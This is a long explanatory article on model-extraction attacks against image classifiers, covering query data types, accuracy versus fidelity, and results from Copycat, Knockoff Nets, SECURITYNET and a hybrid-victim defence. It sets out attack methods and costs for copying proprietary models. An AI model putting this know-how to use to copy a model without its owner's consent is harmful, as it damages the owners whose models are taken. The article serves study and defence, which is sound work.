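# How much data an attacker needs to steal a model: matching the input type versus the full task domain

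## What is model stealing, and in what ways can the attacker's data match the victim's?

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is an attack that tries to copy a machine-learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. Companies often charge customers to send inputs to a model through a programming interface and receive its predictions, without showing them the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. An attacker who sends enough inputs to this victim model can train a second model, called the substitute model, on those inputs and the predictions returned. The substitute may then behave much like the victim.

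*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for stealing a model. Some attackers want the model itself, because designing it, collecting the data and training it cost money. Others want a local copy for reconnaissance, so they can search for inputs that fool the victim model or for signs that a particular person's data was used to train it.

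A model usually accepts a much wider range of inputs than its owner trained it to handle, so an attacker has a choice of what to send. For example, a classifier trained to name 200 species of bird accepts any photograph, and it will name a species even if the photograph doesn't contain a bird. An attacker could collect photographs of birds, which match the classifier's task, or photographs of anything, which match only its input type. Arbitrary photographs are easy to find, but data that matches the task may be harder to get, particularly if the victim model classifies medical scans.

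### The attack step by step

To steal the bird classifier, the attacker collects photographs, which need no labels, and sends them to the victim. For each photograph, the victim returns either a hard label (just "western grebe") or soft labels (a list of 200 probabilities that add up to one). Each query takes time or money, so the attacker works within a query budget, a limit on the number of inputs sent to the victim.

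The attacker stores each photograph next to the victim's answer. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, call the result a transfer set and write it as $\{(x_i, F_V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B}$, where $x_i$ is a photograph, $F_V$ is the victim and $B$ is the query budget. Next comes the choice of a network for the substitute, $F_A$, which need not have the same architecture as the victim. Training adjusts the substitute's weights to shrink the gap between its answers and the stored ones. The usual measure of the gap for one photograph is the cross-entropy

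$$H(F_V(x), F_A(x)) = -\sum_{k=1}^{200} F_V(x)_k \log F_A(x)_k,$$

which is smallest when the substitute's 200 probabilities equal the victim's.

The last step is to test the copy on bird photographs that neither model was trained on. Researchers can run this test in a published experiment because they control both the victim model and the attack. A real attacker often has no such test set and must guess how good the copy is.

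Engineers use nearly the same method, called knowledge distillation, to compress their own large models into small ones, but they normally have access to the original model and its training data. Other attackers infer private details of a model from side channels such as power consumption and timing, or solve for its exact weights. Neither approach requires the attacker to choose which photographs to collect.

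### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two senses. Let $f_V(x)$ be the victim's top class for image $x$, $f_A(x)$ the substitute's, and $y$ the true species. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, give the standard formulas for a test set of $N$ images:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f_A(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f_A(x_i) = f_V(x_i)\big).$$

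The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Accuracy compares the substitute's predictions with the true labels, while fidelity compares them with the victim's predictions, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the test set has ten photographs and the victim gets eight right. It labels the common tern in image 9 an Arctic tern and the vireo in image 10 a warbler. Three substitutes might score as follows.

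| Model | Images 1–7 | Image 8 (grebe) | Image 9 (common tern) | Image 10 (vireo) | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | Arctic tern | warbler | 8/10 | – |
| Substitute A | right | right | Arctic tern | warbler | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Substitute B | right | right | right | right | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Substitute C | right | loon | right | finch | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Substitute A copies the victim perfectly. Substitute B classifies birds better than A but is a worse copy of the victim. Substitute C has the same accuracy as the victim but disagrees with it on three images out of ten, including one that both models get wrong in different ways. Matching the victim's accuracy therefore does not show that the attacker has reproduced its behaviour.

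A substitute's accuracy and its fidelity to the victim constrain each other. If the victim classifies eight of ten images correctly and the substitute agrees with it on nine, the substitute must get between seven and nine right, depending on whether the victim was right or wrong about the image on which they disagree. The distinction between accuracy and fidelity hardly matters when the victim is nearly perfect, but it matters a good deal when the victim is mediocre. Which measure is more important also depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants a working bird classifier doesn't benefit from copying the victim's errors. Jagielski and colleagues argue that fidelity matters for reconnaissance, because an image altered to fool the copy is more likely to fool the victim too if the two models agree closely.

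Matching data does not guarantee perfect fidelity either. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the complete training data and all the training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. So fidelity below 100% does not by itself show that the attacker chose the wrong photographs.

### Input type and task domain

Orekondy and colleagues, who also use bird classification as their example, use notation that distinguishes the two kinds of match. The input type, $X$, is the set of all inputs the victim accepts. For the bird classifier, this is every possible colour photograph, including those without birds. The task domain is a probability distribution over that set, $P_V(X)$, from which the owner drew the training photographs. Nearly all of its weight is on pictures of the 200 species, with more on the kinds that were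 common in the owner's collection, perhaps adult birds in good light. The attacker draws photographs from their own distribution, $P_A(X)$.

Any $P_A$ on $X$ will produce well-formed queries. Matching the task domain is a much stronger condition, since it requires $P_A$ to resemble $P_V$.

The attacker trains on one distribution and succeeds or fails on the other. Training minimises the average cross-entropy over photographs from $P_A$, but the accuracy that interests a thief is

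$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_V}\big[f_A(x) = y\big],$$

the chance that the substitute names the right species for a photograph from the victim's own task. A substitute that reproduces the victim's answers on every photograph of a car and fails on birds is worthless by this measure. One that names birds correctly and gives wild answers for cars has succeeded completely. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a paper on defences, accordingly describes the attacker as pursuing a surrogate goal, set by the query data, in place of the real one. It adds that stealing is "generally inevitable" when the two distributions are close enough and the query budget is sufficient, because the victim has to serve honest customers well on that same task. That is an argument about an ideal case, though. It leaves open how close is close enough, and what happens when the distributions are far apart.

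A more ambitious attacker could try to match the victim on all of $X$. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction, and they prove that for some networks the number of queries required grows exponentially with the network's width. Natural photographs of a given subject are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so matching the victim on only those photographs is far easier.

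### Four kinds of attacker data

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attackers' data into four groups by its distance from the victim's training set. The middle two are in-domain and off-domain data, which they call "problem-domain" and "non-problem-domain".

| Kind of data | Relation to the bird task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Same distribution as the victim's training set | More photographs from the very collection the owner used |
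| In-domain | Same subject, another source | Hobbyists' pictures of birds at garden feeders |
| Off-domain | Right input type, other subjects | Photographs of cars, kitchens and dogs |
| Artificial | No real photographs | Computer-generated pictures, or random coloured noise |

In-domain data matches the subject of the task but not its distribution. The hobbyists' pictures will contain too many robins, come from worse cameras, and include species outside the 200. Off-domain data matches only the input type. Two early attacks, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, became known for querying victims with such photographs. The attacker can also make artificial inputs, for instance with an image generator. These have the right type too, and how closely they resemble birds depends on how the attacker makes them. An attack is data-free when the substitute trains only on artificial inputs.

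### Inputs, labels and knowledge of the task

"Having the data" can mean at least three things, and papers on the subject often run them together.

An attacker may have inputs, such as photographs, without having labels for them. The owner of the bird classifier paid experts to name the species in each training photograph, while the attacker uses the victim model to label theirs. Jagielski and colleagues study an attacker who takes part of a public set of 1.3 million images, treats it as unlabelled, and uses it against a victim trained on a billion labelled private images. They find it natural to assume the attacker's images are unlabelled, since an attacker presumably has their own images that need labels.

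*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) compares attackers who learn from the victim's soft labels with attackers who already have the true labels, and finds that the victim's answers add little benefit. This suggests that an attacker with true labels has little reason to query the victim, and that other attackers mainly gain labels for their data.

The third thing an attacker may have is knowledge of the task. The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* does not know what the victim's classes mean. The victim returns probabilities for classes 1 to 200, and the attacker can train on them without knowing that class 57 is a grebe, since training needs only the numbers. Jagielski and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the attacker usually knows as much about the task as the model's designer.

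An attacker may have some of these without the others. A rival birdwatching company may have a million unlabelled bird photographs and a full list of species, and lack only the labels. Someone who stumbles on an unnamed interface may have plenty of photographs but not know that it identifies birds. An ornithologist may have a species list but no photographs to send to the model. Knowing the task matters here mostly because in-domain data is hard to find without it.

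### Disputed borders

Oliynyk and colleagues found the four kinds hard to apply to real experiments when they classified 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They had to infer most of the categories from the experimental set-ups, because few of the papers stated what their attacker was supposed to know, and some that did then ran experiments under different assumptions.

Suppose a researcher has 12,000 labelled bird photographs, trains the victim on half of them and gives the other half to the simulated attacker. Under a strict definition of original data, only the photographs that trained the victim count, so the attacker's half is in-domain. Under a looser definition, anything from the same distribution is original. Oliynyk and colleagues use the looser definition because the attacker's half is far closer to the training set than a hobbyist's pictures would be, which seems right. Such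 splits are common. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, divides each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. Results from such a split apply to an attacker who holds a random sample of the owner's collection, which few outsiders would have.

Large general image collections pose a different problem when the victim is a bird classifier, because they are likely to contain some birds. Some researchers remove the overlapping categories before the attack, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues counted all such attacks as off-domain because, in every paper concerned, more than half of the images were off-domain. Under this rule, a set of photographs with 40% birds would count as unrelated, so a claim that unrelated images are enough to steal a model depends on how carefully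 the overlap was checked.

"Data-free" varies in meaning more than the other labels. Some researchers reserve it for attacks that use no real data at any stage. Others require only that the substitute never trains on real data, so the attacker may first use real photographs of, say, cars and dogs to train an image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt this weaker definition because the strict one is hard to enforce, since many attacks that send the victim no real images rely on a generator that somebody else trained on real ones. They concede that an attacker who needs real photographs for the generator needs just as much data as one who sends those photographs directly to the victim.

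Other papers use different terms, and not always consistently. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) calls an attacker "distribution-aware" if the queries share semantic content with the victim's training data, and "knowledge-limited" if they do not. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same terms, but its distribution-aware attacker draws from the victim's own distribution, possibly with overlapping images, and its knowledge-limited attacker uses a different dataset. Someone who queries the bird classifier with an independent set of bird photographs is therefore distribution-aware in the first paper but knowledge-limited under a literal reading of the second.

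Surveys disagree on how to classify the attacker's data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, separate data-free from data-based attacks, which puts pictures of birds and pictures of cars in the same class. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use three classes: problem-domain, non-problem-domain and data-free. Their problem-domain class covers data "from the same or similar distribution" and so merges original with in-domain data. They cite two attacks, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, as examples of problem-domain attacks and, in the next subsection, as examples of non-problem-domain attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues list both attacks only as off-domain.

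The double entry could be justified because Knockoff Nets is a procedure for querying and training that does not specify which photographs to send. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* runs it on a slice of the victim's own dataset, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) includes a test in which the attacker can get data closer to the victim's training distribution. But Zhao and colleagues instead credit Knockoff Nets with "sophisticated domain adaptation techniques". This poorly describes a method that its inventors present as two steps, querying and training, with an optional learned strategy for choosing images. It is safer to classify each experiment by the data it used than by the name of the attack.

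By this count, 17 of the 47 papers use original data, 17 or 18 use off-domain data, 15 use purely artificial inputs, and only four or five use in-domain data. The ranges reflect one paper that sits on the border between two blocks of the table. The counts total more than 47 because six papers tested more than one kind of data. Oliynyk and colleagues call in-domain data the least developed area, but they think it may be the most practical scenario for image classification. For example, an attacker who knows that the victim model identifies birds can look for pictures of birds.

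The victims in these papers are mostly simpler than a classifier of 200 species. All but two of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10 (small images in ten everyday classes), MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). Classifying attacks by their query data also misses some use of real photographs, because the substitute may start as a model already trained on a large general image collection, even if the queries contain no real images. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not state their substitute's starting weights.

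## Can a model be copied with inputs of the right type but the wrong subject?

Until 2018, researchers who studied the theft of neural networks usually gave their attacker at least some data similar to the victim's. This practice may have come from knowledge distillation, where the training data is already available. According to *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2021), Bucilă and colleagues made artificial inputs to compress models in 2006 and thought these inputs should match the real data as closely as possible.

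Papernot and colleagues made a similar assumption in a 2017 attack. They had a victim network label a small set of handwritten digits and trained a substitute on the answers. They then calculated which pixel changes would push a digit towards the border between two classes, sent the altered digits to the victim, and trained again on the enlarged set. Most of the later queries were artificial, but all were derived from real digits. Tramèr and colleagues had copied some very simple models in 2016 using only made-up inputs. When Orekondy and colleagues tried that method on their image classifiers, it did no better than chance.

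If attackers needed a starting set of the right kind, the owner of a model for retina scans would have some protection just because retina scans are hard to get.

### The first copies made with unrelated photographs

Correia-Silva and his colleagues doubted that attackers needed images from the model's own domain. Other researchers had shown in 2015 that image networks give confident answers to pictures that people can't recognise as anything, and an attacker might learn something from such answers. The group's first experiments, published in 2018, covered facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings. With off-domain photographs alone, every copy reached at least 93.7% of the original model's performance.

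The 2021 paper extended the attack, called Copycat, to seven tasks. For each task, Correia-Silva and colleagues divided the available images into a set to train the victim, an in-domain set for the attacker, and a test set. They used the same off-domain pool for every task. To build it, they merged two large public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, then removed the labels and duplicates, which left 3,088,392 photographs.

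The victim returned only hard labels. Because it had to sort unrelated images, such as kitchens and dogs, into seven facial expressions, it chose some expressions far more often than others. The attackers therefore repeated images from the rare classes and dropped images from the common ones before training the copy. In the main test, the copy had the same architecture as the victim. The last three columns below give the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the victim's, with every class weighted equally.

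| Task | Classes | In-domain queries | Copy from in-domain images | Copy from off-domain images | Copy from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 101,104 | 58.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 55,000 | 94.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 65,660 | 93.8 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Everyday objects | 9 | 269,100 | 94.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 19,600 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
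| House numbers | 10 | 26,032 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 30,000 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

The off-domain copy beat the in-domain copy on all seven tasks, which would surprise anyone who expected matching data to work better. Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied the victims into AlexNet, an older and smaller network. Those copies kept between 78.0% (human actions) and 99.2% (digits) of the victim's accuracy. Correia da Silva (2023), in a doctoral thesis also called *Copycat CNN*, reports that all seven main copies reached more than 96.4% of their victims' F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

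These percentages are relative to the victim's accuracy. The human-action victim was right only 69.2% of the time, so its best off-domain copy was right about 67% of the time. The percentages are also inflated for tasks with few classes, since random guessing would get half of the pedestrian answers right. And they measure accuracy, not fidelity, although Correia-Silva and colleagues describe a perfect copy as one that is right and wrong on the same images as the victim.

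They also tried the attack on Microsoft's commercial interface for recognising emotions in faces. One million off-domain photographs gave a copy with 90.3% of the service's accuracy, and 1.5 million gave 96.2%. Doubling that to three million added only 0.2 points. At Microsoft's price of one dollar per thousand queries, the first million cost about $1,000.

### The difference in the number of queries

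Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) object in *Attackers Can Do Better* that the off-domain attacker in Copycat's comparison sent many more queries than the in-domain attacker. For victim models trained on CIFAR-10, they list 3.4 million off-domain queries for copies with 94.0% accuracy, and 269,000 in-domain queries for copies with 90.0% accuracy.

The 2021 Copycat paper gives slightly different numbers. Its off-domain pool has 3.09 million images, and its task covers only the nine classes that CIFAR-10 shares with a similar dataset, STL-10. The victim's accuracy is 95.2%, which puts the two copies at about 93.7% and 89.9%. Oliynyk and colleagues cite the 2018 version, which may account for the difference. They also list the victim's answers as probabilities in one table and as labels in another. The second is right, because Copycat used hard labels.

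The objection remains just as strong, because the off-domain attacker had many more images in all seven comparisons. The ratio was smallest for everyday objects, at more than eleven to one, and was about 158 to one for pedestrians.

The 269,100 in-domain images may also have been less varied than their number suggests. Correia-Silva and colleagues say that an attacker can enlarge a small set by cropping, rotating, blurring or otherwise altering its images. STL-10 has only 1,300 labelled photographs per class, or 11,700 for nine classes, and 269,100 is exactly 23 times that. The attacker seems to have had about 11,700 different photographs, each in 23 versions.

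Copycat showed that a very large set of unrelated photographs can beat a much smaller set of related ones, but not that each unrelated photograph is as useful as a related one. On most of the tasks, most of the unrelated photographs were unnecessary, because accuracy levelled off at around 100,000. Only human actions, with its 101 classes, needed about a million. For everyday objects, 100,000 is fewer images than the in-domain attacker sent.

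### Knockoff Nets and its reproduction

Knockoff Nets (Orekondy et al., 2019) gave its attacker some advantages over Copycat's, because the victim returned soft labels and the substitute started from a pre-trained model. Its four victims included the classifier of 200 bird species, a classifier trained on Caltech-256 to recognize 256 kinds of object, and a model that grades retina scans for diabetic eye disease.

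Correia-Silva and colleagues also varied the pool from which the attacker drew images. One pool held the victim's own training images without their labels. Another mixed the training images of all four victims with two general collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. The last held only the two general collections, so this attacker had no access to any victim's data.

The attacker could pick images from each pool at random or adaptively. In the adaptive version, a reinforcement-learning program learns during the attack which images most improve the substitute and sends more like them. This is useful with the mixed pool, where most photographs are irrelevant. Orekondy and colleagues report that adaptive selection saved queries in some settings. More surprisingly, random selection from an unrelated collection already gave a good copy. With ImageNet photographs, the Caltech copy reached 75.4% accuracy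 against the victim's 78.8%, and the bird copy 68.0% against 76.5%. The retina copy did worse, at 47.7% against 58.1%. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, an independent reproduction, used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of the 1,000 classes, and tested three of the original victims and two new ones. The table includes the paper's count of how many of each victim's labels also occur in ImageNet.

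| Victim's task | Classes | Labels also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 256 | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| Birds | 200 | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Retina scans | 5 | none | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | none | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | none | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

The Caltech and bird results are close to the original ones. The retina victim was much better than the one Orekondy and colleagues trained, but its copy kept a smaller share of the victim's accuracy (75% instead of 82%).

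These copies learned from soft labels, and the number of classes affects how much worse a copy does without them. In a separate run, the soft-label copy of the bird classifier was weaker, at 54.8%, and the hard-label copy reached only 18.0%. Copycat worked with hard labels, but six of its seven victims had 30 classes or fewer, and it sent 30 times as many queries.

### Were the photographs really unrelated?

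The Caltech result is weak evidence that unrelated photographs are enough, because 42% of the victim's labels are also ImageNet labels. Many of the attacker's queries were therefore pictures of things the victim had learned to recognise. Another sign of this overlap is that the same paper's detector for off-domain queries caught only 63% of the ImageNet photographs sent to the Caltech victim, while wrongly flagging 44% of genuine Caltech pictures.

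Counting shared labels also understates how much the subjects of two image collections overlap. CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, while ImageNet labels dozens of dog breeds separately, so the two can have no labels in common even though both contain many pictures of dogs. The paper later says that ImageNet contains the same families of classes as CIFAR-10 and the bird collection. For the bird classifier, then, a label overlap of 1% means that the attacker had few pictures of the right species but plenty of pictures of birds.

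Copycat's pool has this problem as well. ImageNet and COCO contain many cars, dogs and people, and two of the seven tasks were recognising everyday objects and spotting pedestrians. The paper describes removing duplicates from the pool but does not mention removing those subjects. Oliynyk and colleagues' guidelines for such experiments say that researchers must check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training or test data. They add that removing the shared images can make an experiment more representative of the intended attacker.

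Traffic signs and retina scans are the clearest cases in the reproduction, and their results were very different. The traffic-sign copy reached 97% of the victim's accuracy. ImageNet does have a class of street signs, but at 100 images per class it made up only a thousandth of the queries, which can hardly explain that result. The traffic-sign copy also did as well as the Caltech copy, when it should have done far worse if the attack depended on overlap between the queries and the task. So an attacker can copy at least some models with photographs that have almost nothing to do with the task.

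The retina copy is poor. Guessing among five equally common grades would be right 20% of the time, so part of the copy's 53.5% has no value to an attacker. This matters in practice because medical models are the kind an attacker would most like to copy using photographs of something else.

The sign model may be so much easier to copy than the scan model because signs differ in simple shapes and colours that turn up in all sorts of photographs, while the grades of eye disease differ in small details that hardly ever appear outside a retina scan. Two tasks are not enough to test this guess.

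### Unrelated photographs without variety

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* also reports the reverse experiment, which used retina scans to query the other four victim models. Retina scans are colour photographs, and all four models accept them as input. The copies made with retina scans reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy, compared with between 70.9% and 94.8% for copies of the same models made with ImageNet photographs.

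Both sets of queries had the right input type but were mostly off the subject. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of diversity in the queries. Retina scans all look much alike, so a victim model trained to classify birds or traffic signs will probably assign them to only a few classes, and the attacker learns little about the rest.

A milder form of this appears in the main experiment. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled few of the ImageNet photographs "horse" or "deer". The copy recognised 79% of horses and 84% of deer, compared with 96% and 95% for the victim. For cars the gap was only two points (95% against 97%). An attacker can see such a shortage in the victim's answers, and the paper suggests adding images for the classes affected. Copycat repeats rare images, which takes less effort but adds no new information about horses.

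Repetition does not help when a class never appears in the victim's answers. Correia-Silva and colleagues generated three million images of random coloured pixels and sent them to their seven victim models. The answers did not cover all the classes, and the attack failed. With photographs, they obtained examples of every class in every task, but they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed for other victims.

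The retina test shows that the right input type alone is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Retina scans are less varied than ImageNet photographs, but they are also less similar to birds, signs and household objects, and to the everyday pictures on which the substitute was pre-trained. An attack with 100,000 photographs of cars would separate these explanations better, because those pictures share a subject but look like ordinary scenes.

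### A larger test on public models

Copycat, Knockoff Nets and the reproduction each trained most of their own victim models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, suspected that such victims give a false picture of how well attacks work. They collected 910 image classifiers that other people had published, and used 389 of them, trained on five datasets, for the main stealing experiments.

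The attacker received soft labels and trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, as the substitute. In the standard setting, it queried each victim with half of the victim's own training images. For victims trained on four of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attack with a subset of ImageNet.

Off-domain data made the copies worse on all four datasets. Their average accuracy fell by 19.0% for CIFAR-10 victims, 27.8% for classifiers of house numbers, 21.4% for birds, and 41.7% for CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The drop for birds came even though the ImageNet subset included many bird species and held about 100,000 images, compared with some 5,000 from the victim's own data. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether these drops in accuracy are percentage points or shares of the earlier accuracy. They suspect that the drop was larger for house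 numbers than for CIFAR-10 because house numbers look less like ImageNet photographs than CIFAR-10 images do. They conclude that off-domain data does not benefit model stealing.

This result is compatible with Copycat, in which the unrelated photographs won every time, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Copycat compared off-domain images with a modest in-domain set from another source. Zhang and colleagues compared them with the victim's own training images, which are the best queries an attacker could hope for, so it is no surprise that ImageNet did worse. An attacker without the original data learns little from this comparison about whether to use ImageNet or collect bird images.

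The substitutes in this test were also rather poor. With 25,000 original images, half of CIFAR-10's training set, the average copy reached only about 80% of its victim's accuracy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a small substitute without pre-training reached 85.2% accuracy with only 20,000 original images and hard labels. Its victim had 93.6%, so the substitute reached about 91% of its victim's accuracy.

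Zhang and colleagues trained their substitutes for 30 passes through the data. When they switched to a larger network, accuracy fell by a further 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that a more complex substitute doesn't help. Another explanation is that 30 passes were too few for both networks, and that this reduced the larger one's accuracy more.

Earlier work by Orekondy and colleagues produced much better copies of bird classifiers. To explain the disagreement, Zhang and colleagues point out that both the victim and the substitute in those experiments had been pre-trained on ImageNet. On this account, unrelated queries succeeded partly because the two models already had something in common before the first query. The same doubt applies to the traffic-sign result in the reproduction, where both models were also pre-trained.

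The test is still the broadest of its kind, and it rules out the strongest reading of the earlier papers, that the subject of the photographs makes no difference. An attacker who uses an ordinary training recipe without special care gets a considerably worse copy with photographs from outside the task domain.

### Results up to 2025

*Attackers Can Do Better* (March 2025) collects published results of attacks on CIFAR-10 models. Several newer off-domain attacks used hard labels and only 30,000 queries, about a hundredth as many as Copycat. Their copies reached 80% to 83% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the victims. Another attack, which merges pairs of unrelated photographs into single images, reached 89.6% against its victim's 90.5%, using an estimated million queries or more. So the Copycat result has held up for CIFAR-10, and later attacks have achieved most of that accuracy with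 fewer queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues did not run an off-domain attack themselves. In their experiments with in-domain data, an attacker did better when its images were more complex than the victim's, rather than simpler. They say further study is needed to see whether this holds for off-domain images. Such a pattern would fit the failure of the retina scans, but that test was not designed to measure complexity.

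CIFAR-10 is also an easy target by current standards, because it has only ten classes and ImageNet covers them well under other names. The victims in *Attackers Can Do Better* have at most 21 million weights. *SECURITYNET* includes larger and newer models, up to designs from 2022, and its attacks on them did poorly. The copy of one classifier with about 145 million weights reached only 25.6% accuracy, even though the attacker had half of the victim's own training images. The study used weak substitutes, so a more careful attacker could probably do better. These experiments don't show how much better, or whether unrelated photographs would be enough to copy the vision models that companies sell in 2026.

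## Why do answers on unrelated inputs reveal how a model does its own task?

The copy of the traffic-sign model worked even though almost none of the attacker's photographs showed a traffic sign. This is possible because an ordinary classifier computes an answer for every input in the same way, whether or not the input belongs to its task. When the bird classifier receives a photograph of a sofa, it applies the same tests for shape and texture as it would to a wren, and spreads its 200 probabilities accordingly. A sofa with streaky brown upholstery might get 30% for one species of sparrow, 20% for another, and almost nothing for any gull. Although the photograph shows no bird, the attacker learns from these probabilities that streaky brown texture counts towards sparrows and against gulls.

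### What the answer to a sofa contains

A network such as ResNet-34, which many of these experiments use, works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the image $x$ into a list of 512 numbers called features, written $h(x)$, which record how strongly various visual patterns appear in the image. The last layer has a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$. It uses them to compute a score for the class, $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

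$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Dividing the probability of class $i$ by that of class $j$ and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h(x) + (b_i - b_j).$$

If the attacker's substitute starts with exactly the same features as the victim, the attacker can compute $h(x)$ for the sofa and use the victim's soft labels to get the left-hand side of the equation. The unknowns for each pair of classes are then 512 differences in weights and one difference in constants, so 513 photographs give enough equations to solve for them. The same photographs work for every pair, because each answer covers all 200 species.

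The photographs in this calculation don't have to show birds, but their features must differ, because two nearly identical pictures give nearly the same equation. This may be why retina scans worked so badly as queries.

Real attacks fall short of this ideal. Owners often adjust the earlier layers when they train a model for a task, so the victim's features differ somewhat from the substitute's. Attackers also train on many thousands of photographs instead of solving equations. But the calculation shows how a pre-trained substitute helps. It already has general visual features, so the attacker needs the victim's answers only to learn how those features map to classes.

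### When the victim behaves differently outside its task

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues use a simple example to show when this reasoning fails. The inputs are points $(x, y)$ with $x$ between 0 and 100, and the victim model separates two classes with the line $y = \alpha x$, where $\alpha = 1$. The task domain is the strip where $x$ is between 20 and 80. The attacker wants to match the victim inside this strip but doesn't know where the strip begins or ends.

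If a model's decision boundary is one straight line across the whole input space, an attacker can find it with queries from anywhere in that space. An attacker who queries only outside the task domain and learns that the boundary passes through (10, 10) and (90, 90) can draw the correct line through the task domain between them.

Now suppose the boundary stays the same inside the strip but follows $y = 40 - x$ to its left and $y = 160 - x$ to its right. The same attacker finds the boundary points (10, 30) and (90, 70) and joins them with the line $y = 0.5x + 25$. This copy misclassifies part of the task domain, such as the point (25, 30), which lies above the victim's boundary but below the copy's.

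Shafran and colleagues measure the extra difficulty by counting parameters. The original line has one parameter, its slope. Each additional line has two, a slope and an intercept, so $k$ additional lines bring the total to $1 + 2k$. According to Shafran and colleagues, the minimum number of data points is one more than the number of parameters.

| Boundary outside the task domain | Parameters to estimate | Points needed |
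|---|---|---|
| Same line as inside | 1 | 2 |
| One new line on each side | 5 | 6 |
| Two new lines on each side | 9 | 10 |

These numbers are not query counts, because a classifier's answer only shows which side of the boundary a point lies on, and finding one point on the boundary takes several queries. But the task is the same in all three rows, and the attacker has to estimate more parameters only because they can't tell which ones matter.

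Off-domain answers therefore help only as far as the victim model's behaviour outside the task domain shares structure with its behaviour inside it. Shafran and colleagues suggest that large models behave fairly independently in different regions of the input space. If their behaviour were completely independent, only queries in the task domain would be useful. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance (one in ten million) of falling in the task domain for CIFAR-10 models, and a 0.01% chance for MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

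The successful copies made with ImageNet photographs suggest that an image classifier's behavior in different regions of inputs is much less independent than this. The formula for the scores gives a reason to expect that, because the last layer applies the same weights $w_k$ to a photograph of a sofa as to one of a bird.

### A victim with unrelated answers outside its task

To find out how much attacks depend on this shared structure, Shafran and colleagues built victims without it. Each hybrid victim $V_h$ combines the original model $V_o$ with a second model $V_f$ that has different decision boundaries. The original model's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, decides which of the two answers:

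$$V_h(x) = \begin{cases} V_o(x) & \text{if the confidence of } V_o \text{ on } x \text{ is above } \tau, \\ V_f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A hybrid bird classifier would still return believable probabilities for an image of a sofa, but they would show nothing about how the original model tells sparrows from gulls. Shafran and colleagues made the second model's decision boundaries about as smooth as the original's, so that both would be about equally hard to learn and an attacker could hardly tell the two models' answers apart by their statistics.

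A low threshold $\tau$ lets many off-domain inputs get the original model's answers, while a high one gives false answers to some genuine inputs. Shafran and colleagues also halve the scores before computing the confidence (a "softmax temperature" of 2), which makes the confidence more reliable but also lowers it. For example, with three classes and scores of 6, 2 and 0, the confidence falls from 98% to 84%, which is below a threshold of 95%. In one configuration with that threshold, the hybrid's accuracy on its own task was only 60.4%, too low to be useful to customers.

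Attacks on the hybrids produced less accurate copies, and their success came to depend on how much original data the attacker had. Shafran and colleagues plot the fall in accuracy but give no single figure for it. At the highest thresholds, part of the fall must occur because the hybrid performs badly for all users, including the attacker. This explanation is weaker at moderate thresholds, where the result supports their claim that off-domain attacks rely on informative answers to inputs outside the task domain.

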